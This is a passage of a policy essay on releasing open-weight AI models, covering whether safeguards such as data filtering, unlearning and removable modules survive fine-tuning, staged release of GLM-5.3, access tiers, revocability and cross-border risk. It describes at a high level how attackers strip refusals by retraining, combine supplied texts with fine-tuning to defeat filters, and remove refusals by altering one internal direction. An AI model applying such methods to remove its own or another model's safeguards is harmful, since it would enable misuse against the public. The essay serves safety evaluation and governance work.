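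Zhang adds that defenders may hesitate to use AI in their most important systems because it still makes mistakes. An attacker can use a tool that fails nine times out of ten, but a hospital can't install an automatic fix that might shut down its records. Zhang also cites an early poll of experts suggesting that the balance between attackers and defenders may favour attackers, at least in the short term. In the longer term, models could help developers remove whole classes of flaws, which might make software much harder to attack, but nobody has measured the balance over either period.

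Amodei's doubt that broad access favours defenders is therefore reasonable for hacking, but the evidence doesn't show that attackers always gain more. The National Cyber Security Centre found that ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks, which suggests that many organisations could still protect themselves. The finding is less reassuring for organisations that have neglected those precautions for years.

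His argument is stronger for biology, where defence is much slower. Open models could help researchers design vaccines and detect outbreaks, but the practical barriers that hold back a novice in the laboratory also slow a vaccine team. No study has directly compared these gains and losses. The 2025 laboratory trial gives some reason to think that few attackers could yet exploit slow defences.

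## Whether safeguards last after release

A safeguard that survived retraining would let a developer publish a more capable model under the same limit. In the earlier example, a developer with a limit of 60 points could publish only models that scored below 45, because a skilled team could add 15 points. If a lasting safeguard cut that gain to 5 points, the developer could publish models that scored below 55, and users would also get those models' other abilities.

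Trained refusals don't achieve this, because people can remove them from a model they have downloaded. Researchers have therefore tried to take the dangerous knowledge itself out of finished models, which they call unlearning. Tse and colleagues report that these methods tend to hide knowledge instead of removing it. Inventors of such defences often say that a model withstood retraining on thousands of examples or more. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, know of none that lasted beyond several hundred steps when other researchers attacked it. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model has processed a small batch of text.)

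The most promising approach so far is to leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has to teach it to the model from scratch.

### Training without the hazardous texts

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models from scratch with and without texts on dual-use biology, which could help either a vaccine maker or an attacker. They listed telltale terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The stricter filter dropped all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training collection and 9% of a smaller collection used at the end of training. The milder filter used a small classifier model to review the flagged documents in the smaller collection, and dropped only about 5% of that collection. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

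Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers tested the models on harmless questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the public version of this test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

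The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Those added safeguards also quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the models further on unrelated text, as a hospital or university might do, while the filtered models gained none of the missing knowledge.

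O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. They admit that dropping so many documents might have effects that standard tests miss. A clinic would want to know whether such a filter had also removed ordinary advice on infectious disease, which a developer could check by testing the model on it directly.

Ten thousand steps is a long retraining run by the standards of earlier research, but not for an attacker. It took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle is getting good training data. The harmless dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous one would need rarer expertise. That would stop most lone novices, but a state weapons programme already employs the experts. Casper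 and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a barrier the data would be.

### Where filtering fails

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and supplied each one with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. One of the safeguards added after training blocked models from using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

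This is a serious weakness because people now routinely connect models to search engines. But a person who can find the right paper can also read it without the model, so the weakness is smaller than it first appears. Someone with no training in biology may not know what to look for, and a model that lacks the same knowledge may search just as badly. Casper and colleagues find this plausible but know of no direct test on large models. If so, filtering would still protect against novices who depend on the model to plan the work.

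Filtering seems to work for scientific facts, which appear in relatively few documents, but much less well for general behaviour such as writing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds it more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Hacking is a harder case than biology because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues list it among the open questions. When Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, it was therefore using filtering in an area where there is little evidence that it works.

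The quality of the filter also matters. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's gpt-oss study as a case where filtering didn't work, but developers rarely publish what they removed, so outsiders can't tell whether the method failed or the company applied it badly. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that filters are hard to get right for dual-use information but still favors them over safeguards added later, because none of those has proved robust.

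### Newer results, for and against

O'Brien and colleagues had tried to strengthen their filter by adding false biology to the training data, but this gave no clear improvement and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success in *DETER*. They trained a model on filtered text but periodically adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting the unwanted material. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. The model had only 1 billion parameters, and the suppressed knowledge was ordinary medicine, chosen as a test case. The method would need to suppress knowledge of virology without damaging knowledge of medicine before it could help a clinic.

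Results from specialised biology models are less encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The researchers trained models of 35 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. This made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at viral proteins but no worse at others. However, the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes the protection as "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Developers usually publish the weights of such models, which are small and easy to modify, and some have cited filtering as a reason that publication is safe. Evidence that filtering lasts in language models is evidently not enough to assume the same of protein models.

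### Keeping part of the model back

A developer that filters out virology also deprives the vaccine researchers who need it. Training a second, unfiltered model for them could nearly double the cost. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get both versions from one training run:

1. Before training, the developer adds a small module to the model for each sensitive field.
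2. When the model trains on virology, the virology module always learns from the text, while the shared part of the model learns from it only some of the time.
3. After training, the developer deletes the module from the public version and keeps the complete model for approved users.

They tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module weakened the model in that field about as much as filtering would have, and hardly changed its general performance. Across models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, both methods suppressed the unwanted knowledge more strongly in larger models.

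Modules have an advantage over filtering when some hazardous texts are unlabelled, which is likely in a collection of billions of documents. When Roland and colleagues removed half the labels, the filtered model predicted texts in the removed fields as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. With the modules deleted, the figure was 60%, where lower means better removal. Some of that 60% is probably general language ability, which the public model should keep. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar advantage when some labels are wrong.

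These experiments are weaker evidence than *Deep Ignorance* about what a determined attacker could do. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the deleted knowledge with only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect that training on more text would restore part of it. They also didn't test what happens when a developer later trains the model to follow instructions, which could blur the separation.

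*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) addresses that later training. The researchers use mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks called experts. They direct hazardous material to particular experts, keep it there during instruction training, and then remove those experts from the public version. Whoever holds the removed experts has to guard them, because a thief could use them to reassemble the full model.

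Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) treats separating dangerous abilities from general intelligence as a research question, although the company already publishes open-weight models. That caution is sensible, because Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and larger models may learn a subject from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses, or work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. Casper and colleagues consider both questions unresolved. Roland and colleagues found a trend in the opposite direction, but only in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

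### Testing the versions that others could make

OpenAI tested gpt-oss by retraining it as an attacker might. Tse and colleagues say such tests require full access to the weights. They recommend testing again whenever a developer materially changes the training data, the methods or the form of release. They also want developers to estimate, before training, how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, since that difference tends to grow as models get larger.

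Few developers do this. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing evaluation methods suit closed models and overlook the distinct risks of open ones. They propose four practices for open-weight models and review 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

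Even developers who want to test whether safeguards last have no agreed method for doing so. Researchers measure a safeguard's strength in different ways, using steps, tokens, computing power or effort, so their results are hard to compare. A defence that stops one kind of alteration may fail against another, and testing every kind would cost too much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says it is unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behaviour when people can tamper with it.

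Simulated tampering gives a lower bound on the worst case, because a better attack may exist that nobody has tried. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results of their own attacks this way. Tse and colleagues are less careful, and say that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound on what attackers could extract.

A safeguard that withstands every attack in testing may still be broken after release. For example, suppose 20 expert teams attack a safeguard, each with a 3% chance of success. There is a 54% chance that all of them fail. But if 100 equally skilled teams then attack the published model independently, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. One success is enough, since that team can share its copy.

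### What a developer would have to show

Before counting on a safeguard in a release decision, the developer should describe the attackers it is meant to stop, as Zhang recommends doing before any test. A filter might stop a novice working alone but not a state laboratory. Once all training is finished, the developer should test the exact weights it plans to publish and give people who didn't design the safeguard enough time and resources to attack it. Outsiders are needed because they have so often broken defences.

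The tests should cover combinations of attacks. In this invented example, the limit is again 60 points.

| Version tested | Score on the dangerous skill |
|---|---|
| Same model trained without the filter | 70 |
| Filtered model as released | 25 |
| Filtered model with reference texts supplied | 45 |
| Filtered model after retraining | 40 |
| Filtered model after retraining, with reference texts supplied | 62 |

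The filter makes a real difference, and the model would pass each test separately. The developer should still withhold the weights, because an attacker can combine the two methods and exceed the limit. A combined score of 55 would be more encouraging, but the developer would need a margin for attacks the testers hadn't thought of.

The score also has to measure something close to the danger, and a multiple-choice biology test doesn't. A developer would need a laboratory trial like Active Site's, but one that compared the altered model with the best open model already available. The developer should also measure the benefits on the filtered version, since people would receive that version.

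No published study of filtering or removable modules meets this standard for a model near the frontier. Until one does, a developer can use these methods as an extra precaution but should set its capability threshold as if attackers could undo them.

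## Whether delayed or restricted access could bring the same benefits

Until safeguards keep working after a model's weights are released, a developer that fears misuse of its best model has to look for other ways to share it. Seger and colleagues count a benefit in favor of open release only if people couldn't get it more safely another way. If a hosted service or a weaker open model would give people nearly everything they need, the case for publishing a dangerous model is weak.

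Suppose Sierra Leone's health ministry wants an assistant that answers nurses' questions in Krio, the country's common language. Some clinics have no internet. The ministry wants to keep patient records in the country, and it can't afford to start again if a supplier leaves. The table compares five alternatives to publishing a leading model's weights immediately.

| Option | Cost | Offline use | Language adaptation | Privacy | Independence | Research | Main misuse risk left |
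|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Provider sets the price | No | Partial, if the provider allows fine-tuning | Provider sees the data | No | Limited | Abuse that monitoring misses |
| Subsidised hosted access | Low while funding lasts | No | Partial | Provider sees the data | No | Limited, but more people can afford it | Abuse that monitoring misses |
| Vetted download | Hardware and security | Only on secured machines | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, for approved people | A leak, which amounts to open release |
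| Smaller open model | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not on the best models | Low now, rising as small models improve |
| Publication after a delay | As for open release, but later | Later | Later | Later | Later | Later | The same model, facing better-prepared defenders |

### A closed tutor in Sierra Leone

A trial in Sierra Leone's schools gives good evidence that a closed service can help people in a poor country. In *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI describe a randomised trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. They assigned half of the maths classes in each school and year group to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini that mostly asks students questions instead of giving them answers. Teachers planned the lessons, and pairs of students shared a tablet or computer for two of the four weekly maths periods over eight weeks.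 The other classes had ordinary lessons.

The classes with Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That sounds more dramatic than it is, because it implies that students in low- and middle-income countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year.

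The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. The benefit varied by grade and starting level. Grade 8 classes gained about 0.35 standard deviations, while grade 7 classes did slightly worse with Gemini than without it. Students who began one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while those who began one standard deviation below gained about 0.06.

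The trial leaves the question of dependence open. It compared Gemini with having no AI, so it doesn't show whether an open-weight tutor would have done as well. Although a field monitor at every school charged the devices and dealt with technical problems, nine teachers complained about the internet or the power supply. The Gates Foundation and Google's charity, Google.org, supported the work. A nine-week trial can't show whether schools would keep using the service after the monitors left, or who would pay for it.

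Google also replaced the underlying model during the trial, on November 18, 2025. The schools didn't choose the change, though the new version may have been a better tutor. A health ministry that had checked the old version for dangerous medical advice would have to check the new one, perhaps at short notice. With a downloaded model, the ministry could decide when to switch.

The evidence on language is encouraging but limited. One teacher recalled that a student switched Gemini to Krio and it then taught the laws of indices in Krio. The ministry would need Krio-speaking nurses to test a similar service's medical answers before relying on it.

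### Price, language and patient records

With hosted access to a closed model, the ministry would still pay more than it would for an open one. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) lists output at $50 per million tokens for Anthropic's Fable 5 and $3.48 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the ministry's assistant handled 10,000 consultations a day and wrote 500 tokens in each, the output alone would cost about $91,000 a year with Fable and $6,400 with DeepSeek.

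A subsidy of 93% would make the prices equal. A foundation might pay $85,000 a year for this, and the provider could still monitor for misuse. But the ministry would then depend on the foundation as well as the provider, and could face a bill fourteen times as large when the grant ended. A cheaper closed model would narrow the price gap, and it may be good enough for many of the ministry's questions.

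Hosted fine-tuning could preserve much of the benefit for neglected languages. Thinking Machines Lab, which runs one such service called Tinker, describes it as a stage between ordinary hosted access and open weights. Customers train the model on their own data with their own methods, but the company keeps the weights and can monitor customers or end their access. The ministry could use such a service to train a model on Krio questions and answers. It probably couldn't change how the model splits Krio words into tokens, so each answer might still cost more than one in English. The company acknowledges that fine-tuning also allows worse misuse than ordinary hosted access does.

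Privacy is harder to preserve because monitoring requires the provider to see what customers send. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable so that it can study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. In the Sierra Leone trial, the researchers recorded all 113,344 messages between students and Gemini, and removed identifying details before analysis. The ministry could remove patients' names before sending a question abroad, but a patient with a rare illness in a small village may still be identifiable.

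### Downloads for approved users

A developer could instead give copies of the weights only to people it has checked. In *Beyond the Binary*, the Centre for Future Generations suggests doing this for models that exceed safety thresholds but have clear scientific value. As examples of this kind of access, it cites dbGaP, an American archive of genetic studies, and the UK Biobank, which holds health data from British volunteers. Both give data to approved researchers who accept security rules.

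A ministry approved to receive the weights could adapt the model to Krio and keep patient records on its own servers. A foreign company couldn't switch the model off, although it could refuse to supply the next version.

The main danger of restricted access is a leak. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance a year of losing the weights through theft or carelessness. With 20 recipients, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 18%, and with 200 it is 87%. A leaked model could reach any attacker in the world, whereas a leak from a medical database harms the people whose data it holds. People would also soon remove the model's safeguards. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with its refusals removed appeared after OpenAI published the weights.

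Vetted downloads therefore suit a few well-protected institutions, but the ministry couldn't safely put such a model on laptops in hundreds of clinics. Two teachers in the Sierra Leone trial worried about the loss or theft of tablets. If the ministry kept the model on a central server to protect it, clinics without a connection would lose access.

Researchers can do some of their work without holding the weights. The Centre for Future Generations recommends sandboxes, isolated environments where people can experiment with a model but can't copy it. Thinking Machines Lab would let vetted safety researchers examine a model's internal workings.

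Both arrangements require someone to decide in advance who deserves access. Thinking Machines Lab credits open weights with several findings about how shallow trained refusals are, including that researchers could remove them by altering a single direction in a model's internal activity. A gatekeeper might not have approved the people who made these findings, particularly if they came from a little-known university. But researchers can often find such weaknesses in smaller models, so this isn't a strong reason to publish the most dangerous models.

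A smaller open model adapted to Krio is still the best alternative for the clinics without a connection. The Centre for Future Generations likewise advises supporters of openness to help people adapt existing open models instead of just releasing more powerful ones. With the smaller model, however, remote patients with complicated cases may get worse care than patients in the capital.

### Two plans for widening access

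The Centre for Future Generations and Thinking Machines Lab both reject a simple choice between open and closed, but they organise the alternatives differently.

*Beyond the Binary*, published in July 2025 and again in February 2026, proposes tiers of access based on how safe a model has proved to be. Government AI safety institutes would work with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons to set the risk thresholds and testing methods. A developer might then have to present a safety case, a structured argument that links precise claims about a model's safety to evidence. Most models would remain open, but more dangerous ones would be available only to verified users or in sandboxes. Developers committed to openness would help pay for these arrangements.

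The Centre also asks whether some future models will be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. It accepts that this may be the safest outcome. The health ministry could tolerate going without a model whose withheld abilities were mostly in virology or hacking, but would find this much harder to accept if the same model were also far better at diagnosing children. The developer would then have a strong reason to offer the medical abilities through a hosted service or a filtered model.

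Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from July 2026, describes how one model could move through several stages:

1. Defenders get early hosted access to find weaknesses, repair their systems and prepare for misuse.
2. Vetted defenders can fine-tune the model to build better protective tools.
3. Vetted safety researchers study its internal workings.
4. The public gets monitored access, which shows the company how people try to misuse it.
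5. The company publishes the weights if the evidence supports doing so.

The order of the stages can vary, and a model may never reach the last one. At each stage the company would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". A model could then become more available as society's defences improve, whereas a fixed tier could keep it restricted after the danger had passed.

But the company admits that it hasn't settled what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what should stop progress or how to measure whether society is ready. Without those rules, a developer can call almost any release schedule safe. The Centre's proposal is better on this point because outsiders would set the standards. Even so, Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that restricting weights to verified users and approved purposes would need careful new design.

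The company's release of its Inkling models was a fairly easy test of the plan, since they were not among the most capable. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before publication, and the company trained versions of it to comply with harmful requests. Neither exercise showed a material danger beyond that of existing open models. A model that did add danger would be a harder test.

### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

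Z.AI applied a shorter version of this idea to GLM-5.3, a model with serious hacking abilities. According to Axios, Z.AI announced the model on August 14, 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during the later stages of training. This was only partly an accident, because Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws.

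Tse and colleagues, who include Z.AI staff, report that Z.AI released the model in stages. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered the model through its API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. At launch, Z.AI also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws in their code, which could help unpaid maintainers of important software.

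eWeek quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying a model's weights for safety reasons. The delay was therefore a useful precedent. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that it was also temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no end date for this requirement. A ministry could plan around a two-week wait much more easily than an indefinite one.

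The process had clear limits as a safety measure. Z.AI selected the partners and judged the results itself. It also announced the length of the delay at the start, so the testers' findings could change the schedule only if Z.AI was willing to postpone publication. The improved refusals protected only the hosted service, and Z.AI conceded that it couldn't control how people would modify or use the published model.

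### How much time a delay gives defenders

Delaying a release protects people only if defenders use the extra time. Defenders with early access to a model that finds software flaws can repair their own systems while attackers lack the weights. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to responsible disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and waits for a repair before publishing the details.

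The comparison is helpful but incomplete. The details of a software flaw are nearly harmless once everyone has installed the patch, but a published model can still be used to find new flaws, including in software written after its release. Defenders therefore have to keep searching after the delay ends.

Two weeks is very little time to fix these vulnerabilities. Z.AI's ledger listed about nine per project, and Axios reports that more than 1,000 were of high or critical severity. Some maintainers may have learned of them before the launch, but others are volunteers with little time. Users then have to install the fixes.

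In the earlier example, defenders had to repair about four-fifths of their flaws to return to their original level of risk. Suppose, again with invented rates, that each organisation repairs half of its remaining flaws in each period of fixed length.

| Organisation | Time to repair half | Repaired after two weeks | Repaired after six months | Delay needed to repair 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 7 days | 75% | Nearly all | 16 days |
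| Ordinary business | 30 days | 28% | 98% | 70 days |
| Hospital with old equipment | 180 days | 5% | 50% | 14 months |

A two-week delay would be nearly enough for the software company but would hardly help the hospital. Waiting 14 months for the hospital would keep the weights from other users long after those users were ready. It might be better to publish sooner and pay for repairs to hospitals' systems. If the hospital could repair half its flaws in 60 days instead of 180, the necessary delay would fall from 14 months to less than five.

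Defences against biological weapons take far longer, so a developer could instead wait for a particular protection, such as reliable screening of orders for synthetic DNA. But if governments neglect that protection, the model could stay closed forever, so the developer should also set a date for reviewing the decision. Thinking Machines Lab adds that if the stages take too long, defenders will be learning from an outdated model.

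Delay does the health ministry limited harm because it can use an older open model in the meantime. If the older model gives good advice in 70% of consultations and the new one in 72%, a delay of 180 days at 1,000 consultations a day means 3,600 fewer consultations with good advice. That is a real loss, but much smaller than the loss from having no AI for six months. The ministry's hospitals may also gain from the delay if their software suppliers are among the defenders with early access.

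Suppliers in many countries won't get restricted access. Before Anthropic offered a Mythos-class model to the public, it gave selected institutions access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Gordon reports that the programme eventually reached institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea. People elsewhere benefited when those institutions repaired widely used software, but couldn't use the model to check systems built only for their own country. A fairer programme would reserve places for hospitals and public agencies in poorer countries.

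### When a gatekeeper withdraws access

Whatever form hosted access takes, someone can end it. In *The Off-Switch Problem*, Schoemaker calls this "revocability" and argues that development experts have largely overlooked it while concentrating on prices, infrastructure and skills. A ministry can pay its bills, train its nurses and still lose the service because of a decision in another country.

The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the clearest example. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), Anthropic received no detailed explanation for the order, and Fable returned only on July 1, 19 days after it was issued. Z.AI used the episode to promote its open models, saying that advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Two months later, Z.AI briefly restricted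 its own GLM-5.3.

Schoemaker considers building a national model for protection largely a trap. If a domestic supplier is just as hard to leave, the ministry has only exchanged one dependence for another. Schoemaker would rather make suppliers easy to replace, through contracts that guarantee continuity and a right to leave, common technical standards, and a mix of closed, open-weight and regional models.

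A right to leave would mean that the health ministry owned its Krio recordings, test questions and training examples, so that it could adapt another model quickly. The contract could require the supplier to give a year's notice before raising prices or retiring a model, and to keep a tested version available while the ministry checked its replacement.

However, a contract can't override an export-control order. Only a government could promise to exempt hospitals and other essential services, or to give them time to switch before an order took effect. It might break that promise if it thought a model was an urgent danger, so the ministry would still need a substitute it controlled.

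A smaller open model could serve as that substitute. In the earlier example of childhood pneumonia, a hosted model raised the share of cases treated correctly by 12 percentage points and a local one by 10. If the hosted service failed for 19 days and the nurses saw 1,000 such cases a day, they would treat 2,280 more cases incorrectly with no substitute, and 380 more with the local model ready.

This protection depends on someone continuing to publish reasonably good small models. It also wouldn't help a ministry that needed an ability found only in the most dangerous models. In that case a developer could place a copy of the model with a trusted institution in the region, which would run it for approved users if the main service stopped. The institution would have to protect the weights as carefully as the developer does, and the developer's government might forbid the transfer.

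## Who decides, and what follows if others release anyway

The company that develops a model usually decides whether to publish it, host it or give copies to a few institutions. Its government occasionally overrules that decision, but the people who might die as a result of it rarely have any say.

### A limit the company sets for itself

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy with conditions for releasing its most capable weights on December 3, 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). DeepSeek puts each new model in one of three tiers for each risk.

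| Tier | The model's ability in that field | Main conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Strict safeguards, tests without external filters, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and a documented margin of safety below DeepSeek's red line |

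Much of this is good practice. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek will prefer safeguards that still work after release and will record each model's contribution to the accumulated risk as well as its marginal risk. DeepSeek also commissioned Concordia AI to assess one of its recent models independently.

But a model's tier can change when rivals release their own models. If Moonshot releases a stronger model, a DeepSeek model that needed the committee's approval last week could fall into L1 this week, even though it is just as dangerous.

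DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). 刘 doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. Even a scrupulous committee would be deciding how much danger people in Brazil or Kenya should face, and those people can't question it or vote it out.

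The company's incentives make this worse. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion expects to earn $5 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion, and the release looks profitable. In practice it may lose much less, because a victim would have to trace the attack to the model and then win in court. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that under an opinion of the Supreme People's Court, the provider of a generative AI program in China is liable for harm only if it was at fault.

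A developer may know better than anyone what its model can do, but that doesn't qualify it to say how many deaths are acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls regulators the most legitimate actors to set such limits, and notes that they can consult the public first, as American nuclear regulators did in the 1980s. The same objection applies to closed developers such as Anthropic, which also decides for people outside the company when it withholds a model, and may profit from the scarcity.

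### Harm in countries that had no say

A government can decide for its own citizens, but published weights spread across borders. If Washington approved a release because American hospitals and software companies would benefit, people in Bangladesh would face the resulting danger too.

The danger is also greater where defences are weak. Suppose an attacker starts an outbreak with ten infected people, and the number of cases doubles every five days. A country that detects the outbreak after 20 days has 160 cases. One that detects it after 50 days has 10,240, which is 64 times as many and may be more than its hospitals can isolate.

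Cyberattacks follow a similar pattern. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), guidance from the Chinese standards committee TC260, warns that uneven AI development upsets the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace. Richer countries are also at risk. In late September and early October 2026, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. They used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited in a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). DeepSeek also sells hosted access to its models, so the attackers may not have needed open weights. Still, the case shows how a release decision in one country can harm people in another.

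### May one country accept the risk for others?

The hardest case is a poor country that would benefit greatly from release. If an open-weight model would save thousands of children in Malawi each year but slightly raise the chance of a pandemic everywhere, would it be acceptable for Malawi's government to support its release?

Countries already impose risks on one another without asking when they burn coal, build reactors near borders or let travellers carry diseases abroad. If every exposed country had a veto, any one of them could block almost any technology. Withholding a model also harms people who didn't consent, such as children who die for lack of medical advice. A universal veto would favour the countries that need the model least, because a rich country with plenty of doctors loses little by refusing.

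The opposing argument is that need entitles a country to receive help, but not to endanger people elsewhere. Malawi's government can accept a risk for Malawians, assuming it represents them well, but not for Zambians, who may lose family members in the same pandemic and gain nothing. The countries deciding today are mostly the United States and China, which can't claim the same need.

Small risks also add up. If 50 countries each approved releases that added a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 4.9% a year. A government that claims the right to impose such a risk must allow others to do the same, and few would welcome the combined risk.

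One possible compromise comes from environmental law. Under the Espoo Convention, a treaty mainly among European countries, a government planning a project likely to cause serious cross-border harm must notify and consult the countries that could be affected. Those countries can object and propose changes, but they cannot veto the project. A similar rule for open weights would give exposed countries a hearing before release, while it could still help them.

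Those who gain could also pay to protect those who don't. Suppose a release brings one country $30 billion in benefits and $2 billion in expected harm, and its poorer neighbour $1 billion in benefits and $3 billion in expected harm. Together they gain $26 billion, but the neighbour loses $2 billion. The richer country could spend $3 billion on its neighbour's laboratories and hospitals and still gain $25 billion. If that spending reduced the neighbour's expected harm by more than $2 billion, both countries would gain. The richer country has to spend the money before the release, because compensation after a pandemic can't help people who have already died. This arrangement is much easier to defend for small risks than for a chance of killing millions.

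### What surveys can tell a decision-maker

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey had three rounds, and in each the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They judged users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks, and AI developers and governing bodies most responsible for reducing them. Saeri and colleagues point out that this mismatch creates poor incentives, since those who could prevent the harm aren't the ones who would suffer most from it.

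The experts also estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. They put the chance of a catastrophe from competition between developers, which can hurry companies into releasing unsafe systems, at 16.6%. Even with practical precautions, five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks.

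These figures are less alarming than they sound because "catastrophic" is defined broadly. The 21.5% covers outcomes with more than a million deaths, but also those with more than $100 billion in financial losses or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime already costs about $500 billion a year, so an expert could expect another $100 billion in losses without expecting any deaths.

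Neither the survey of specialists nor the one by Fischhoff and colleagues shows what risks people in developing countries would accept in return for open-weight AI. The first covered 24 risks, but open release itself was not one of them, and a panel of specialists can't speak for nurses in Lagos. Fischhoff and colleagues did ask members of the public what risks they would accept, but only in the 1970s and in one American organisation.

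A useful survey would have to describe both sides of the choice. People would probably answer yes if asked whether powerful AI should be free to everyone, and no if asked whether companies should publish software that terrorists could use. A better question might be:

*A free AI model would help clinics in your country treat more patients correctly. It would also raise the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people somewhere in the world from 3 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000. Should the company publish it?*

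Researchers could vary the numbers in the survey question and ask it in countries with strong and weak health systems. A random sample of about 1,000 people in each country would give results accurate to within about three percentage points. A majority in favour wouldn't mean that everyone else had consented, but it would be better evidence of what the public wants than a company's guess.

### What current rules require

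The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The act exempts developers of free, open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

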